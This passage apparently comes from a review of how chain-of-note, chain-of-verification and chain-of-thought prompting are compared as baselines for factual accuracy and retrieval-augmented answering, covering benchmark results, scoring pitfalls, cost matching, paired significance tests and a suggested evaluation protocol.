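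Training can make a model more resistant to false passages without any notes. Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on questions with each kind of passage, concentrating at every step on the kind it found hardest. Adding a false passage lowered its exact match score from 83.1% to 82.1%, while a version trained only on correct passages fell from 74.0% to 65.4%. Most of the resistance came from including all the kinds of passage in training, since a version that did so without concentrating on the hardest kind fell only from 80.2% to 79.2%. The researchers made the false passages for both training and testing by swapping in a wrong answer, so the model may cope less well with misinformation written to persuade.

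### Later methods built on notes

Several later methods also have the model write about the documents before answering, but change what it writes. *EviNote-RAG* (2025) trains a model to write a note containing only the evidence that supports an answer. Part of the training reward depends on entailment, or whether the answer follows from the note. In the original design, a model could write good notes and then give an answer that did not follow from them. The entailment reward addresses this weakness, but the evidence itself can still be false.

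*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) separates the process into reasoning about the passages, extracting the useful information as a short narrative, and answering. Its prompt lets the model use its own knowledge if the passages don't help but, like the chain-of-note instruction, doesn't include "unknown" as a possible answer. The program stops the model as soon as the extract is complete. A separate call could then answer from the extract alone, without the distracting passages in the prompt, just as factored verification leaves out the draft.

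Other work extends notes to tasks that one search cannot settle. In *DeepNote* (2024), the model keeps a note, updates it as it gathers more information, and uses it to decide what to search for next. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) has the model work through conflicting evidence from different documents in stages before it reaches a verdict. Both methods do considerably more than summarise five passages and judge their relevance, so their results don't show how well the original prompt works.

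## Running the three schemes as fair baselines

Researchers who compare the three schemes often reach different conclusions about which works best, partly because they set up the baselines differently. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared all three on ChatGPT and Vicuna in *Coarse-to-Fine Highlighting*. Their results show how much the ranking depends on the test and how hard a comparison table can be to interpret.

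### All three schemes on ChatGPT and Vicuna

Lv and colleagues used the schemes as baselines for their method, COFT, which puts the important parts of a reference text in bold before the model reads it. COFT looks up the question's names and nouns in Wikidata, finds related names that occur in the text, and ranks them with the help of a small language model. It then bolds the highest-ranked words, or the sentences or paragraphs that contain them.

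The table averages their results. The question-answering rows give exact match across five mixes of documents, in which 0% to 80% of the documents are irrelevant. The FELM rows give F1 across three subject areas. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Direct | CoT | CoVe | CoN | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 39.0 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.0 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
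| ChatGPT, WebQ | 29.9 | 30.3 | 32.7 | 31.6 | 35.6 |
| ChatGPT, FELM | 4.6 | 3.2 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 82.4 |
| Vicuna-33B, Natural Questions | 18.6 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Vicuna-33B, TriviaQA | 50.5 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Vicuna-33B, WebQ | 16.6 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 19.7 |
| Vicuna-33B, FELM | 29.1 | 26.4 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 70.9 |

In the question-answering tests, every method received documents. With ChatGPT, each scheme scores higher than the other two on one of the three datasets. None beats direct prompting by more than 3 points. A paper that used only one of these datasets could have reported any of the three schemes as the strongest baseline, depending on the dataset.

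With 80% irrelevant documents, chain-of-note changed ChatGPT's exact-match score by −2.0 points on Natural Questions, +1.1 on TriviaQA and +3.3 on WebQ, although the method should help most when most documents are irrelevant. Yu and colleagues found large gains under such conditions, but with a model trained to write notes.

Lv and colleagues also tested reading comprehension on RACE-H, a set of English exam questions for Chinese high-school students. ChatGPT scored 65.6% with a plain prompt and between 54.5% and 59.4% with the three schemes. Vicuna improved from 44.8% to 51.7% with chain-of-note and to 56.8% with chain-of-verification. Each question comes with the passage it is about, so chain-of-note had no irrelevant documents to filter out.

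### What the FELM scores measure

The differences on *FELM* are much larger, but FELM tests whether a model can find false segments in ChatGPT's answers, not whether it answers questions correctly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected the answers, split them into segments and had experts label each segment true or false. When prompted directly, ChatGPT found only 5.4% of the false segments on world knowledge, so its F1 was very low.

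A program that labelled every segment false would have an average F1 of about 33% on these three subject areas, which is higher than ChatGPT's score with any of the three schemes. Vicuna's scores are higher, but Chen and colleagues found that its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true segments and its accuracy on false ones) was close to chance in their own tests.

The FELM rows also combine different experiments. Lv and colleagues took the direct and chain-of-thought scores from Chen and colleagues, whose prompts for those two conditions supplied no reference text, which COFT needs in order to run. Adding retrieved text to the plain prompt raised ChatGPT's average to 20.9%, so most of chain-of-note's apparent gain over direct prompting could come from the retrieved text.

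The copied GPT-4 scores match the November 2023 version of the FELM paper, but nearly all the Vicuna scores differ from it. For world knowledge, Vicuna's direct F1 is 34.5% in one paper and 42.1% in the other. Lv and colleagues may have used another version.

One of the COFT control experiments suggests that the setup matters a great deal. With randomly chosen words in bold, ChatGPT's average F1 was still 52.3%, more than twice its score with chain-of-note. About half of COFT's lead over chain-of-note therefore didn't depend on choosing the right words. Asking the baselines to pay attention to the most relevant content made little difference. A run with COFT's prompt and the full reference text, but no bold, would help explain the rest.

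Two papers can use the same benchmark and still not be comparable. *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) also uses FELM with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B, but it judges whole responses and covers only world knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' tests, judging whole responses instead of segments raised ChatGPT's direct F1 on world knowledge from 9.1% to 18.5%.

### Tests on newer models

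In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested chain-of-verification on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They used 528 prompts to ask for facts such as molecular formulas, crystal symmetry and the energy needed to form a compound. Chain-of-verification did not help with any of these.

The two closed models had little room to improve on molecular formulas. Of the formulas each model gave, 1% were wrong for GPT-5.5, 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 20% for DeepSeek and 46% for Qwen. When a program checked the answers against chemical databases and supplied the correct value after a failed check, the error rate fell to 2% for DeepSeek and 1% for Qwen. These two models could evidently use the right formula once they had it, so many of their errors probably came from missing knowledge.

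Chain-of-thought and summaries also did little for a smaller model given retrieved documents. *RankCoT* (2025) tests ways of refining documents before Llama 3 8B answers. The average over six datasets was 42.2 with the original documents, 41.3 with summaries and 41.2 with chain-of-thought. Summarizing resembles chain-of-note's note-taking, but without the instruction to ignore irrelevant passages. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by 3 points on HotpotQA, although it had helped ChatGPT on that dataset in an earlier closed-book test.

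### Different prompts under the same name

Chain-of-verification has several variants, which use anywhere from a few model calls to dozens. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' biography test, the joint variant scored more than 10 points below factor+revise. Whether a new method that scored between the two beat chain-of-verification would depend on which variant was the baseline.

Polat and colleagues count four calls per question for chain-of-verification, one each for the draft, the plan, the answers and the revision. This matches the two-step variant, so their result is weaker evidence against the factored and factor+revise variants.

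Lv and colleagues print COFT's prompts but not those of the baselines, though their timings give some indication of how the baselines were run. On FELM, ChatGPT took an average of 3.86 seconds with the direct prompt and 7.24 seconds with chain-of-verification. Factored verification needs at least four rounds of calls, so one might expect it to take longer, although short intermediate answers could explain the difference. Chain-of-thought took 4.15 seconds, only 0.29 seconds more than the direct prompt, which left little time for the model to write any reasoning.

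Descriptions of the schemes also change from paper to paper. Banerjee and colleagues describe the third step of chain-of-verification as answering the questions and "synthesizing recommendations", but in the original method that step only answers the questions. A prompt that also asks for recommendations would be closer to asking the model to criticise its own draft, which has a poorer record.

A model may also follow the format of a scheme without carrying out its steps. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026) therefore measures whether a response has the required headings separately from whether the model carries out a check. This distinction matters most for joint verification, where a model can write "Verification" and then repeat its draft. The simplest way to detect this is to read a sample of the outputs.

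Two papers handle baselines well. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which concerns matching patients to clinical trials, tries six baseline prompts on separate development data and reports the strongest ones. It warns that a single hastily written prompt would understate what prompt engineering alone can achieve. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives its adapted baselines the same search method and Wikipedia text, and renames them so that readers won't mistake them for the original systems.

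### Copied scores and unequal inputs

Copying a published score avoids rerunning a baseline, but the old and new experiments may differ in ways that are hard to see. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) proposed a method that checks and corrects each sentence before the model writes the next. With Llama 65B, the method's biographies had a FActScore of 72.9, compared with 71.4 for chain-of-verification. The paper took the chain-of-verification score from Dhuliawala and colleagues.

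Both scores come from the same model, but the 1.5-point difference is small compared with other differences between the two papers. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71.8 with an ordinary prompt in Kang and colleagues' tests, while ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, scored 58.7 in Dhuliawala and colleagues' table. A newer version of the model, a different prompt or a change in the scoring software could account for the gap. Rerunning chain-of-verification would have shown whether EVER was better.

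Published numbers also need checking before they are copied, because some may not have been measured. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) reports that its method beats chain-of-thought, but its introduction refers to "our fabricated experimental results", so its figures are not evidence about either method.

Comparisons can also be unfair because one method has more information. *Retrieval is Not Enough* (2025) lists chain-of-thought among the baselines without retrieval and finds that all the methods with documents do significantly better. This shows that the documents help, but not whether chain-of-thought would have used them better or worse than the other methods. Testing that requires giving the same passages to a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and the new method.

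Running the methods on different models causes similar problems, and the original chain-of-verification paper did this with chain-of-thought. Giving the methods different numbers of worked examples does too. If the new method's prompt has six and the baseline's has none, the examples may account for the improvement.

For a reasoning model, the fair comparison is between reasoning settings, not between prompts with and without "Let's think step by step".

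### Right answers that the scoring misses

All three schemes tend to make replies longer, and strict scoring can penalise a long reply even when it is right. In Lv and colleagues' TriviaQA test, with only relevant documents and a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 62.5% on exact match and ChatGPT scored 75.5%, but their F1 scores were much closer, at 81.4% and 86.4%. GPT-4 probably gave many correct answers in a form that did not count as an exact match.

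The same thing may have happened to chain-of-note. On WebQ with 80% irrelevant documents, it cut GPT-4's exact match by nearly two thirds, from 19.7% to 6.9%. F1 fell by less than a fifth, from 38.7% to 31.9%, so judging by exact match alone would exaggerate the harm.

Polat and colleagues show that how missing answers are treated can reverse a ranking. They compared two methods on molecular formulas. One put the correct fact in every prompt, and the other checked the model's answer and corrected it only if the check failed.

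| Method | Errors among the formulas given | Errors and missing answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in every prompt | 0.3% | 43% |
| Check, then correct | 4% | 25% |

The first method looks better if only the formulas given are scored, and the second looks better if a missing answer counts as an error. But when the prompt included the fact, the scoring program found no usable formula in 42% of replies, and 65% of those contained the correct formula in a form it did not recognise, rather than a refusal. About 27% of all replies were right but scored as missing. The program may also have missed right answers from the second method, so a better program could change the figures for both.

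Formatting also caused trouble with Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote formulas with subscript characters that the program could not read, so the automatic checks caught almost none of its errors.

EVER declines a short question when it cannot verify an answer, and chain-of-note may reply "unknown". Counting these true abstentions as errors rewards guessing, so it is better to report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers.

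### Matching the cost

A scheme that uses eight calls should do better than a single answer, so it should also be compared with simpler ways to use eight calls, usually a majority vote over several sampled answers.

Suppose a model faces 100 yes/no questions. It answers 50 of them correctly 90% of the time, 20 of them 60% of the time, and the remaining 30 only 5% of the time, because it has learned something false. Answering each question once gets 58.5 right on average, and a majority vote over nine attempts gets about 64.6. Factored verification with six checking questions also takes nine calls per question. If it raised the score to 64, it would clearly beat answering once but do no better than voting.

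Voting mainly helps on questions that the model usually, but not always, answers correctly. On the 30 questions where the model has learned something false, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A good check could help with those questions, so reporting which questions each method corrects, as well as the totals, is useful.

The number of votes a baseline gets depends on whether the schemes are matched on calls or on output tokens. Suppose a direct answer takes 10 output tokens, a chain of thought takes 150, and chain-of-verification with five questions takes 300 over eight calls. To match chain-of-verification, direct prompting gets 8 votes if calls are equal and 30 if tokens are equal. Chain-of-thought gets only 2 votes if tokens are equal, too few for a majority vote to correct a mistake.

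Input tokens matter too. A model processes five passages once for a chain-of-note prompt, but eight times for eight separate answers to a plain prompt, unless the software can reuse the processing. The added time also varies between tasks. On FELM, ChatGPT took only a third longer with chain-of-note than with direct prompting, while writing notes made Yu and colleagues' trained model about twenty times slower on short questions. For a reasoning model, the count should also include the hidden reasoning.

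In Polat and colleagues' tests, chain-of-verification used four calls per question and didn't improve any of the results. Generating eight answers and reranking them cut the error rate on formation energies from 31% to 21%. This is not an equal comparison, because reranking isn't majority voting and it used twice as many calls, but it does show that extra answers can help on a task where extra checking did not.

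Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT performed much better on FELM with a vote over several chains of thought than with a single direct prompt, although a single chain did not help. To tell whether the reasoning or the voting caused the gain, one would also need to take a vote over several direct answers.

Voting is harder with long texts because no two biographies are identical. For lists, a simple substitute is to keep the names that appear in at least half the samples. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, compared several methods for longer texts. One puts all the samples in a single prompt and asks the model to choose the most consistent. Their own method makes *k* copies of the prompt, adds a different sampled answer to each and has the model answer again. At every step, all the copies write the same next token *v*, the one with the highest value of

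Σ log P(*v* | question, sample *j*, question repeated, text so far), summed over the *k* samples

A claim that occurs in most samples gets support from most copies. The researchers asked six open models to list five achievements for each of 250 computer scientists. Asking the model to choose a sample changed accuracy by −0.7 to +5.0 points, while combining the probabilities raised it by 1.1 to 15.4 points. Combining probabilities is a much stronger baseline, but it needs access to token probabilities.

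### How large a difference has to be

Suppose two methods score 60% and 63% on 500 questions, the number of HotpotQA questions that Kang and colleagues used. If each method had answered its own random sample of 500, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −3 to +9 points, so the better score could easily be luck.

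When both methods answer the same questions, a paired comparison is usually more precise. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help to tell the methods apart, so McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one method gets right. If the methods were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one as the other. In every row below, the scores are still 60% and 63%.

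| Only the new method is right | Only the old method is right | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap this large if the methods are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 1.2 points | 2% |
| 40 | 25 | 1.6 points | 8% |
| 100 | 85 | 2.7 points | 30% |

The same 3-point lead is fairly convincing in the first row but not in the last. If *d* is the share of questions on which only one method is right and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the lead is roughly √(*d*/*n*). With *d* at 13%, as in the middle row, getting the standard error down to 1 point takes about 1,300 questions. If each method were tested on a separate sample of questions, the same precision would take about 4,700 questions per method.

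The test needs each question's result from both methods, scored in the same way. Published averages aren't enough, which is another reason to rerun the baselines. For biographies, one can calculate the difference in FActScore for each person, then the average difference and its standard error.

The questions should also be independent of one another. Ten questions about the same film give less information than ten about different films. Polat and colleagues ran each prompt three times and used the majority result, so that repeated runs did not count as new questions. When they combined results from four models that had answered the same prompts, they resampled whole prompts to estimate the uncertainty.

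They also corrected for running thirteen tests. With a 5% threshold and no correction, thirteen independent tests would produce at least one false positive about half the time, even if no method had any effect. Comparing a new method with four baselines on three datasets involves twelve tests.

### A protocol

The choice of scheme should depend on the kind of error it could correct. Direct answers with voting are a good starting point for questions about a single fact. The table lists suggested baselines for other tasks.

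| Task | Scheme | Additional comparisons | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | Chain-of-thought | Voting over direct answers and over chains | Right, wrong and declined |
| Lists | Two-step or factored verification | A prompt asking only for items the model is sure of; items that appear in at least half the samples | Precision and the number of right items |
| Biographies | Factor+revise | A method that combines several samples; a prompt for a shorter text | FActScore, supported facts per biography and refusals |
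| Questions with retrieved documents | Chain-of-note | The same documents with a plain prompt, with chain-of-thought, and with permission to ignore them | Right, wrong and declined, separated by whether the documents contained the answer |

The following steps apply to all of these tasks:

1. Use the same model version, documents and number of worked examples for every method. With a reasoning model, use the same reasoning setting unless reasoning is what you are testing.
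2. Write several prompts for each baseline and choose between them on questions that are not in the final test. Spend as much effort on the baselines as on the new method.
3. Publish the full prompts and name the variant, for example "factored verification with up to five questions". Give an adapted scheme a new name.
4. Ask every method to put its final answer on a separate line, and grade only that line. Read at least 50 outputs from each method to find right answers that the scoring missed and checks that the model did not carry out.
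5. Save the result for each question as right, wrong or declined.
6. Count calls, input tokens and output tokens, including hidden reasoning, and measure the time. Add a voting baseline with about the same cost.
7. Compare the methods on the same questions with a paired test, give a confidence interval for the difference, and correct for the number of comparisons.
8. Report closed-book results separately from results with documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does this by giving separate scores, with 95% confidence intervals, for parametric knowledge, search and answers based on supplied text.
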